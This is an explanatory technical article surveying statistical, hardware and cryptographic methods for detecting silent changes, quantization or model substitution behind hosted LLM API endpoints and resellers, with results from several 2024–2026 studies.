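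Because this kernel compares each position separately, it misses some real differences. Suppose one model answers "red red" half the time and "blue blue" the other half, while another answers "red blue" and "blue red" equally often. The MMD between them is zero. A kernel that counted only exact matches would detect the difference, but two 50-token continuations at temperature 1 are almost never identical, so on realistic text it would need enormous samples to detect anything.

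At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (a slight statistical bias that lets a company recognize its model's text). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the full-precision originals. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 examples, even when the model was trained on code and tested on Wikipedia. That is encouraging for outsiders, who usually don't know what a provider has retrained a model to do.

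In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run reference copies. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit reference copies, and 11 of the 31 failed. Each test cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the outputs of its Llama 3 8B differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed at the time that they used optimizations that alter a model's outputs. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI.

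Some of the 20 endpoints that passed may still have served modified copies. APIs often return text without the underlying tokens, so the researchers had to compare answers character by character, which weakens the test. In simulations of that setup, the test detected 8-bit quantization of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. The 11 failures also don't show that any endpoint changed, since a company may have served a modified copy from the first day. To look for a change over time, a tester would compare an endpoint's new answers with saved answers from the same endpoint.

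### Reading the probabilities directly

Counting answers is an inefficient way to estimate a token's probability. Suppose an update moves that probability from 73% to 70%. By the formula in the previous section, an 80% chance of detecting the change by counting would take about 3,500 answers from each date. An endpoint that returns logprobs reports the probability in every reply, with slight variation.

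Chauvin and colleagues built logprob tracking on this. They send the letter "x", request a single token of output and record the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. After repeating this $N$ times for each date, they average each token's logprob and compute

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens seen on either date, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ on the two dates. A token can be in the top 20 in one reply and miss it in the next. In that case they fill the gap with the lowest logprob in the reply, because the missing value can't be higher. A permutation test then turns $S$ into a p-value.

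If the 73% example has only two tokens, their average logprobs move from −0.31 to −0.36 and from −1.31 to −1.20, so $S$ is about 0.07. Suppose single readings vary by 0.05. The average of ten readings then varies by about 0.016, so twenty requests would probably reveal a change that would take 7,000 requests to detect by counting.

To find out how small a change the method can catch, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model. Some copies are fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations for between 1 and 512 steps, either by training all the weights or with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead. In others, the researchers deleted some of the weights, from about one in a thousand upward, or added random noise. They used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which made 290 copies in total. When testing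 logprob tracking, they mixed the test requests with unrelated ones so that the logprobs would fluctuate as they do on a busy server.

They compared methods by AUC, the chance that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | AUC on TinyChange (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices |
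| --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The difference in price is the most striking result. Logprob tracking's overall lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, although logprob tracking caught much smaller changes in some tests. Its AUC was at least 0.9 even when the researchers deleted only one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions reached 0.9 only when one weight in 16 was deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. In the one model the researchers measured, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

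The choice of prompt hardly matters. A 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01 compared with the letter "x", presumably because most updates change all of a model's weights and so affect almost any answer at least slightly.

Model Equality Testing's poor performance suggests that comparing text doesn't always work better than grading it. At temperature 1, long continuations vary so much by chance that the variation probably hides a small shift. The algebra questions ran at temperature 0.1, where outputs vary much less by chance.

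### Thirty-seven suspected changes

One-token requests are so cheap that Chauvin and colleagues could send them every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24, in effect one day with the next. This table shows the suspected changes by provider. An endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for one year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
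| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

That is 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, or one every 14 months for an average endpoint. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers ignored any shift with $S$ below 1.0. A shift of 1.0 means the typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The move from 73% to 70% would have been far below that threshold.

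Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights doesn't stop hosted copies from changing. The other three included changes to xAI's Grok 4 and the copy of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

No provider has confirmed any of the 37 cases. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one case looks harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens.

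### OpenAI's zero and its rotating codes

The tracker found no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring OpenAI's endpoints. If they had changed at the average rate, it should have found about six, and the chance of finding none would have been about 0.3%, assuming that endpoints change independently. So OpenAI's endpoints very probably had fewer large shifts than the others. Yet in the spring of 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected between 37 and 223 different system_fingerprint codes for each OpenAI model name they surveyed.

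These findings don't conflict, because the code labels the backend and the tracker measures outputs. A request handled by a different machine or a different build of the serving software may return a new code with much the same answer. Zhu and Zhang (2026) found in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* that neither the code nor any other metadata from the four providers they tested predicted how stable a model's answers were.

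Averaging also hides this kind of rotation. If requests go to a hundred slightly different machines, and the mix is about the same today as yesterday, the average logprobs will hardly move. A tester who compared single answers would see much more variation. In another experiment, Zhu and Zhang repeatedly asked a model to rank ten candidates. Agreement between identical requests was only 0.805 on the same day (perfect agreement would be 1) and 0.800 across days, so waiting a day made almost no difference.

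The tracker's count of zero covers only large, lasting shifts in first-token probabilities during the months of monitoring in 2025.

### Prompts on the border

Most endpoints return no logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that needs only the first token of each answer. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more first tokens are tied or nearly tied as the most probable.

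A low temperature makes these prompts extremely sensitive. If two tokens have logits that differ by $\Delta$, the leading token's probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

When two tokens tie exactly for the lead, each has a 50% probability at any temperature. Suppose an update then puts one ahead by a logit difference of 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%. At temperature 0.001, the same update has no visible effect on a prompt whose leading token was already ahead by 2, because that token comes up practically every time both before and after the update.

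The theory behind B3IT generalizes this. For small changes and large samples, the success of the best possible test depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J_z^{\top}\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h$$

Here $h$ is the direction in which the update moves the model's weights, $J_z$ describes how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and $\Sigma(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ measures how spread out the token probabilities are. With two candidate tokens, the expression reduces to

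$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=p(1-p)\left(\frac{\delta}{T}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the update changes the gap between the two logits.

As $T$ approaches zero, $\delta/T$ grows without limit. On a tied prompt, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4, so the ratio goes to infinity. On any other prompt, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta/T}$, which falls faster than $1/T^2$ rises, so the ratio goes to zero. With $\delta=1$ and a temperature of 0.1, the squared ratio is 25 for a tied prompt and about 0.005 for a prompt with a gap of 1. Halving the temperature raises the first to 100 and cuts the second to less than 0.000001. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition. The split fails to appear only when an update moves all the tied logits by exactly the same amount, which almost no update does.

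Rounding creates exact ties between logits, which in theory should almost never occur because a logit can be any real number. Small variations from changing batch sizes can also reverse near-ties. This is presumably why border inputs give varying answers even at temperature zero.

The theorem describes the limit as the temperature approaches zero, but B3IT normally runs at exactly zero, where many endpoints behave differently from what that limit would suggest. Chauvin calls this a mystery in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. He writes that providers certainly hard-code some behavior at temperature zero, but that there still shouldn't be such a jump. B3IT evidently works at zero anyway, though the theorem doesn't fully explain why.

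### Finding border inputs and watching them

B3IT first searches for border inputs by sending very short prompts, three times each, and keeping any that produce more than one first token. It then sends each prompt it keeps 50 times to record how often each token comes up. Three tries will miss a border input with two equally likely first tokens 25% of the time, but more tries would waste requests on the many prompts that aren't border inputs. The choice between two and three tries hardly matters. If 1% of prompts are border inputs, finding one takes an average of 400 requests with two tries per prompt and just over 399 with three.

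The search found at least one border input on 73% of 131 mostly inexpensive endpoints when it tried up to 1,000 prompts, and on 78% when it tried 2,000 and included models that can't turn off their reasoning. A prompt that is a border input for one model is barely more likely to be one for another. Each endpoint therefore needs its own search, and probably a new one after every change.

In the second stage, the program sends the border inputs again and compares the new tokens with the old ones. If an input has two tokens tied at 50% each and the model hasn't changed, three new samples will all be the same token with probability 2 × 0.5³, or 25%. Three identical tokens from one input are therefore weak evidence of a change. But an unchanged model would give three identical tokens on each of five independent inputs with probability 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. An update that broke all five ties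 would produce that result every time.

The false alarm rate depends on how the tester combines results across inputs. The simplest version of B3IT raises an alarm as soon as any input gives a token it never gave before, or fails to give one that it used to. With five evenly tied inputs and three samples each, this would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead calculate each input's total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies, and average it across the inputs. An input that goes from an even split to three identical tokens has a distance of 0.5, and one that splits two to one has a distance of 0.17. Five unchanged inputs average about 0.25, while five whose ties have broken average at least 0.5.

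The distance also gives sensible results for lopsided inputs. If an input used to give one token 90% of the time and the model hasn't changed, three samples will all be that token 73% of the time, and the distance will then be only 0.1.

On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. The best competing method that uses only text, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. B3IT's AUC was 0.87 even for copies fine-tuned for a single step.

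In a field test, the researchers searched 93 endpoints, chose 53 that had border inputs, and checked them once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. With five evenly tied inputs, chance would almost never produce four such days in a row. Eight endpoints met this condition.

One of the eight has an explanation in Together AI's public changelog. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together announced the switch, so it wasn't silent, but software that kept requesting the old model would have received the new one's answers. Two more of the eight involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Chauvin and colleagues note that Together had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on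 January 23 and suggest that other companies may have done the same, which is a guess based on Together's changelog. They offer no explanation for the other five.

Eight changes in about 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from logprob tracking. The difference doesn't show that changes had become more common, because the two studies covered different endpoints and used different alarm rules, and three weeks is a short time for estimating a yearly rate.

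### Adding up evidence over time

A signal too weak to justify an alarm on one day can become convincing if it persists. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a system called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, the system sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. It turns the first token of each answer into a vector (a list of numbers) to produce a fingerprint, a compact record of the model's characteristic outputs. It then measures how far the new fingerprint is from a baseline and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

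It then combines the p-values over time using e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. In the standard scheme, the tester multiplies successive e-values together, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 on an unchanged endpoint is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. This limits the false alarms that would otherwise build up with daily checks. The guarantee requires each new e-value to average at most 1 given the earlier ones, which is harder to ensure when every comparison uses the same baseline, because an unlucky baseline will make all the later fingerprints look slightly off.

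Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models that they ran and altered themselves. It detected a switch to a different model family, a new version, different serving software or 8-bit quantization at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The prompts are fixed, so the system doesn't need a separate search for each endpoint, but each check takes 800 requests, compared with 15 for B3IT.

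Unlike logprob tracking, Stability Monitor has had a detection privately confirmed by a provider. In December 2025 it flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, which said it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

A month earlier, the system had flagged DeepInfra's copy of the open-weight model Kimi K2 at nearly every check, but had never flagged the copy run by Kimi's developer, Moonshot. DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours. It may have been sending requests to a shifting mix of machines, and Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this can make it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

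### What these tests can't see

The cheapest methods need the most access, which is more limited on the newest models. Testers can't get logprobs from GPT-6 Astra or set its temperature, so they can't use logprob tracking or run B3IT at the low temperature that makes it so sensitive. They can still compare the model's answers at the default temperature, but they will need many more answers to detect a small change.

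A related problem arises when the provider hides a model's reasoning. The model may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, and the tester pays for them without seeing the first one. B3IT couldn't monitor two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock for this reason. Stability Monitor ignores the reasoning and uses the first token of the visible answer, which works but costs more.

Providers can also refuse requests for very short outputs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on the gateway OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices in the table above, generating 16 tokens instead of one would raise the yearly cost of logprob tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70. Tracking would still be very cheap at that price, but not if the minimum were much higher.

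Some changes don't affect the first token of a response. A setting that ends answers sooner can leave their openings unchanged, and a new filter against one jailbreak won't affect the response to "x". Chauvin and colleagues consider such cases rare because most realistic changes involve the model's parameters. That is reasonable for retraining and quantization, but less so for filters or account-based routing, which providers can change without altering the weights.

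A provider that wanted to hide a change could learn to recognize the test requests and answer them as before. A stream of requests containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend making the requests look like ordinary traffic and spreading them across accounts and locations. They also point to a rank-based uniformity test that other researchers designed to resist evasion.

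Even a perfect detector would show only that something had changed, without identifying the kind of change. Parasail's failed machine, Together's substitution of a different model and a single step of fine-tuning can all produce a positive result.

It is also a poor guide to whether users should care. When Gao and colleagues compared copies of Llama models on coding problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Chauvin argues that small changes are fine as long as providers disclose them, so that users can check their own applications. A user who gets an alarm without any disclosure has to do the same check, by running a scored test on the tasks that matter to them, with all the questions and repeated runs that requires.

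## Checking that the model served is the model named

A customer who pays a hosting company for Llama 3.1 70B needs a reference to check that the company is serving that model. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or a library of answers from known models. Comparing today's answers with last month's can't settle the question, because if the company has served a smaller model since the first day, tests for change will find nothing.

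An identity test also has to ignore many of the changes that a test for change should detect. If a developer tells Llama 3.1 70B to act as a travel agent or raises its temperature, its behavior changes but it is still the same model, so an identity test should still identify it as Llama 3.1 70B.

### Asking the model its name

Asking an endpoint which model it serves is an unreliable check because many models can't identify themselves correctly. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that of 42 model versions tested, only a few, mostly open-weight ones, correctly gave their name or origin. Only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind, probably because developers train models on text generated by other companies' models.

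Asking a model to identify itself is little help, even if it gives the right name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put identity questions to four open-weight models and their 8-bit copies, 500 times each. The answers gave at most the model family and developer, which don't distinguish a large model from a smaller one in the same family, or either from a quantized copy. The models answered direct questions about size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also supply a false name. When the researchers added the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba generally adopted that identity, though some occasionally contradicted it.

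### Recognizing a model by its habits

A wrong name can still identify a model if the model gives it consistently. The question "Who created you?" separates Phi-3-mini, which identifies itself as GPT-4, from the larger Phi-3-medium, which correctly identifies itself as Phi. For LLMmap, a tool that uses patterns like this, Pasquini and colleagues looked for prompts whose answers differ as much as possible between models and as little as possible between setups of the same model. Their roughly 50 candidates included greetings that mix several languages and requests for dangerous instructions, included because each model phrases refusals differently. They chose eight that worked well together.

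They then trained a small neural network to recognize each model from its eight answers. For every model, they simulated 75 applications with different system prompts and sampling settings, some of which also gave the model retrieved documents or told it to reason step by step. The network identified the right version 95.35% of the time on average when tested on applications with settings it had never seen, and about 90% of the time with only three prompts. When they left a model out of the training and only added its answers to the library afterward, the average fell to 81%. This lower figure is more relevant to everyday use because new models come out often.

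LLMmap was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with Smaug-Llama-3-70B, another company's fine-tuned version of it. If a provider fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and kept the name, LLMmap might still identify it as Llama 3 70B. That result would be reasonable for identifying the model, but anyone using it to monitor the endpoint would miss the change.

Quantization is even harder for these tools to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training samples per version, but accuracy was between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to distinguish unrelated models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80%.

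A test that is too sensitive can produce false accusations. Cai and colleagues also compared the answers from several API services with those from their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, always choosing the most probable token. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and serving software probably explain this, so a tester who required identical text would accuse every provider of substitution.

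### The rank-based uniformity test

A tester who has a copy of the model can do better by measuring how typical the endpoint's answers are of that copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, called RUT, based on this idea. The tester takes 100 prompts that real people sent to ChatGPT. For each prompt, they get one answer of up to 30 tokens from the endpoint and 100 answers from their own copy.

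They then score every answer by how unexpected its wording is. At each position, the reference copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so an answer made entirely of first choices scores zero. Next, the tester finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers to that prompt:

$$r=\frac{a+Ub}{100}$$

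Here $a$ is the number of reference answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, $b$ is the number that score the same, and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 62 of the reference answers and ties with none, $r$ is 0.62.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, the values of $r$ should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model will usually pick more tokens that the reference copy considers unlikely, which pushes the values toward 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are, after sorting them from smallest to largest:

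$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value. With four prompts, the evenly spaced values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give 0.02. The values 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, well above the usual 5% threshold of about 0.46.

Zhu and colleagues tested this against a provider that sends some share of requests to an altered model and the rest to the genuine one. They averaged the test's power over every share from 0 to 100%. A perfect test would score close to 1, while a useless test with the permitted 5% false alarm rate would score 0.05.

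| Alteration | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (three kinds) | 0.86–0.89 | not tested | 0.89–0.90 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.392 | 0.642 | 0.586 |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.049 | 0.132 | 0.049 |

RUT is very good at exposing a hidden system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety rules. On the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, however, its score equals the false-alarm rate, so it detected nothing. Model Equality Testing also failed on those copies. In tests that completely replaced one model with another, using pairings of five open-weight models, RUT had more power than Model Equality Testing and the one other method it was compared with.

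The two methods gave different results for a copy of Mistral 7B that Hugging Face was serving. Model Equality Testing flagged it in every trial, while RUT flagged it in 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, and when the researchers put the space back, Model Equality Testing's rate fell to 21%. The missing space was not evidence of a different model, though a developer whose software depends on exact text would want to know about it.

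RUT also sends ordinary prompts, each only once, which makes it harder for a provider to recognize test requests and answer only those with the genuine model. Its main limitation is that the tester needs a copy of the model, so it can't be used on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Resellers and diverted traffic

Someone who can't get a closed model's weights can buy access from its developer and use that endpoint as the reference. This is useful for checking relays, also called gateways, which resell access to many companies' models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study in which about 46% of unofficial endpoints failed a fingerprint check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

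Zhang and colleagues designed an audit called IRIS that needs only a model's text output. The auditor asks for short random strings, such as eight random digits, because models are bad at randomness in ways that differ from model to model. The auditor first collects strings from the trusted endpoint and from models that a reseller might substitute, then trains a classifier to tell them apart using 179 features, including how often each symbol appears and how long the repeated runs are. The classifier scores each new string by how untypical it is of the advertised model, and a string that scores above a set threshold counts as a "tell".

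The share of tells also gives an estimate of how much traffic the reseller has diverted:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{\hat f-\alpha_1}{q-\alpha_1}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the share of the suspect endpoint's strings that are tells, $\alpha_1$ is that share for the genuine model, and $q$ is that share for the substitute. Suppose the genuine model produces a tell 2% of the time and the substitute 60%. If 19.4% of the suspect's strings are tells, the estimated share that came from the substitute is (0.194 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 30%.

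To test this, Zhang and colleagues mixed real answers from 17 models to imitate dishonest resellers. With 30% of the traffic diverted, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time from 80 requests, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. For substitutes in its library, its estimate of the diverted share was off by about 0.04. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of them close relatives that IRIS couldn't separate well. This omission is significant because a cheaper model from the same family is a natural choice for a reseller who wants to avoid notice. IRIS can separate some close relatives, though. Among six sizes of Qwen3, it identified the right one 93% of the time from a single string and 99.8% of the time from eight.

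In another check, IRIS estimated a diverted share of 0.04 when only the temperature had changed and 0.53 when a different base model had replaced the original. It can therefore distinguish a model swap from a new setting. But a complete swap should give an estimate of 1, so the 0.53 is good evidence of a substitution but doesn't accurately measure its extent.

IRIS is designed to ignore temperature changes, and Zhang and colleagues also leave changes in reasoning effort outside its scope. They argue that a reseller gains nothing from either change when customers pay by the token. If IRIS finds no difference, the model may therefore still be reasoning less before it answers. A detected difference doesn't prove that a reseller swapped models, because IRIS could also distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of copies of one open-weight model running at different hosting companies. The researchers attribute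 this to quantization and differences in low-level software.

Miao, Huang and colleagues describe a simpler relay audit in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026). They ask an endpoint to choose from short lists of letters, numbers, colors and the like. They make 250 requests spread over five such questions and compare the frequency of each choice with stored results from the official endpoint. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. They tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and report high detection rates.

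Each question gives its own p-value, and the audit combines the five with a formula that lets one strong result count even if the others show nothing:

$$p=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\big((\tfrac12-p_j)\pi\big)\right)$$

If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is 0.005. A simple average would be 0.4, and the auditor would miss the substitution.

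Unlike IRIS, this audit sometimes raised an alarm when the researchers changed only the configuration, and the rate of these alarms varied widely between models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result doesn't show whether the relay substituted the model or changed how it runs the model, for example by adding a hidden prompt or a search tool. The audit is therefore a good first check for a customer who just wants what the official endpoint provides, but weak evidence that the relay substituted the model.

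### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

A cooperative provider can make much stronger checks possible. One approach removes the randomness that makes outside tests so inefficient. Many serving programs draw a token by adding random noise $g_i$ to each logit $\ell_i$ and taking the highest total:

$$t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i)$$

A provider can sample a token by adding random noise to each token's score (its logit) and picking the token with the highest total. If the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. A program generates this random-looking noise from a seed, so anyone who has the weights and knows the seed can work out which token the provider should have returned.

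*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test called Token-DiFR. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.3 and 0.9. Adding the noise to the logits gives 2.3 and 1.9, so the endpoint should return the first token. If it returns the second, the test records a gap of 0.4. Rounding can easily reverse a gap of 0.01, but a gap of 0.4 is suspicious, and many such gaps are strong evidence that something is wrong. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from setups known to run the model as specified.

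Honest providers and verifiers agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results at 8-bit precision, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. RUT uses up to 3,000 tokens from the endpoint (100 answers of 30 tokens), yet it detected no change in two of the three 8-bit models. The studies used different models, but the comparison suggests how much information the seed adds.

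The provider only has to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it draws tokens, which adds almost no computation. The verifier has to run the model only once over the finished text, and a model often processes text three to five times faster than it generates it. Because systematic faults affect most answers, the verifier can check a small random sample.

The verifier must have the weights, so customers can use Token-DiFR on open-weight models but not on closed ones. A company with a closed model could use it to monitor its own machines or give the weights to an auditor, whom customers would have to trust. Someone must also decide which differences are harmless. For one Qwen3 model, switching to Hugging Face's software produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit storage. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main baseline for honest behavior and say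 users must decide for themselves whether such a difference matters.

### Keeping a record of the computation

Instead of sharing a seed, the provider can save some of the activations, the numbers that the model's last layer produces for each token. Saving all of them for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves only the 128 largest once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding errors mostly affect small values.

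It compresses the 128 largest activations further by finding a polynomial that passes through 128 points, each made up of a position in the list and the value there. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and another two bytes for decoding bring the record to 258 bytes. The verifier runs the same model over the text and checks whether its largest activations nearly match those in the record.

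The records take little space to store and are quick to check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model on untrusted computers. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The project rewarded the computers' owners for valid work and penalized them for invalid work. The owners didn't know which answers the project would check, so cheating on any answer was risky.

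Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision they tried, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold didn't catch minor changes such as quantization. TOPLOC's records do seem to contain enough information to detect such changes, because a classifier they trained on the records detected 4-bit quantization from only a few tokens. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, was as accurate with records 25 to 75% smaller.

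Neither kind of record proves that the named model wrote the text. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over it and save genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would be pointless, because the provider would have to run the large model anyway. But a model needs less compute to read text than to write it, so a provider might still save money this way. Token-DiFR detects this substitution by checking the choice of each token. Both kinds of record, like Token-DiFR, are useful only to a verifier who has the weights.

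### Secure hardware

Customers of closed models need evidence they can check without access to the weights. One source is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter while it runs. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights loaded into it and signs the hash with a key from its manufacturer. This is a form of attestation, cryptographic or hardware-backed evidence of which configuration produced an answer. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with an earlier one. If the hashes match, the software and weights they cover are the same as before.

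Attestation would give hosted models something like a commit hash, which they now lack. Ristea and Mavroudis see attestation and fingerprinting by outsiders as complementary, because only attestation requires the provider's cooperation.

The protection appears to slow output only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip, with the protection on and off. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%. With a single request, output fell by 15%, but commercial servers rarely handle one request at a time. These figures come from a small model on one chip and may not hold for a frontier model that runs on many.

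Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the published hash. For an open-weight model, they can compute the hash of the weights themselves. For a closed model, they can tell whether the files have changed since last month, but they can't tell whether a safety evaluator tested the same files unless the evaluator recorded the hash. They also need to know what the hash covers. If the system prompt, filters or router sit outside the protected area, the provider can change them without changing the hash.

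### Mathematical proofs

A cryptographic proof lets customers verify the model without trusting a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the text from the customer's prompt. Anyone can check the proof without running the model, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

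Until recently, such proofs took too long to be practical. In 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. Comparing these times exaggerates the progress, because the older estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Solberg puts the improvement over zkLLM, the system behind that estimate, at 40 to 64 times per parameter and token. Producing a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text.

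Sable's guarantee covers every token of the reply, including the random draws and the decision to stop. The provider has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding isn't reproducible enough to prove. On Qwen2.5-32B, this version's top choice of token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions, although on two Qwen3 models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and math stayed within two points of the originals'. Adopting Sable would therefore change a model's behavior. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

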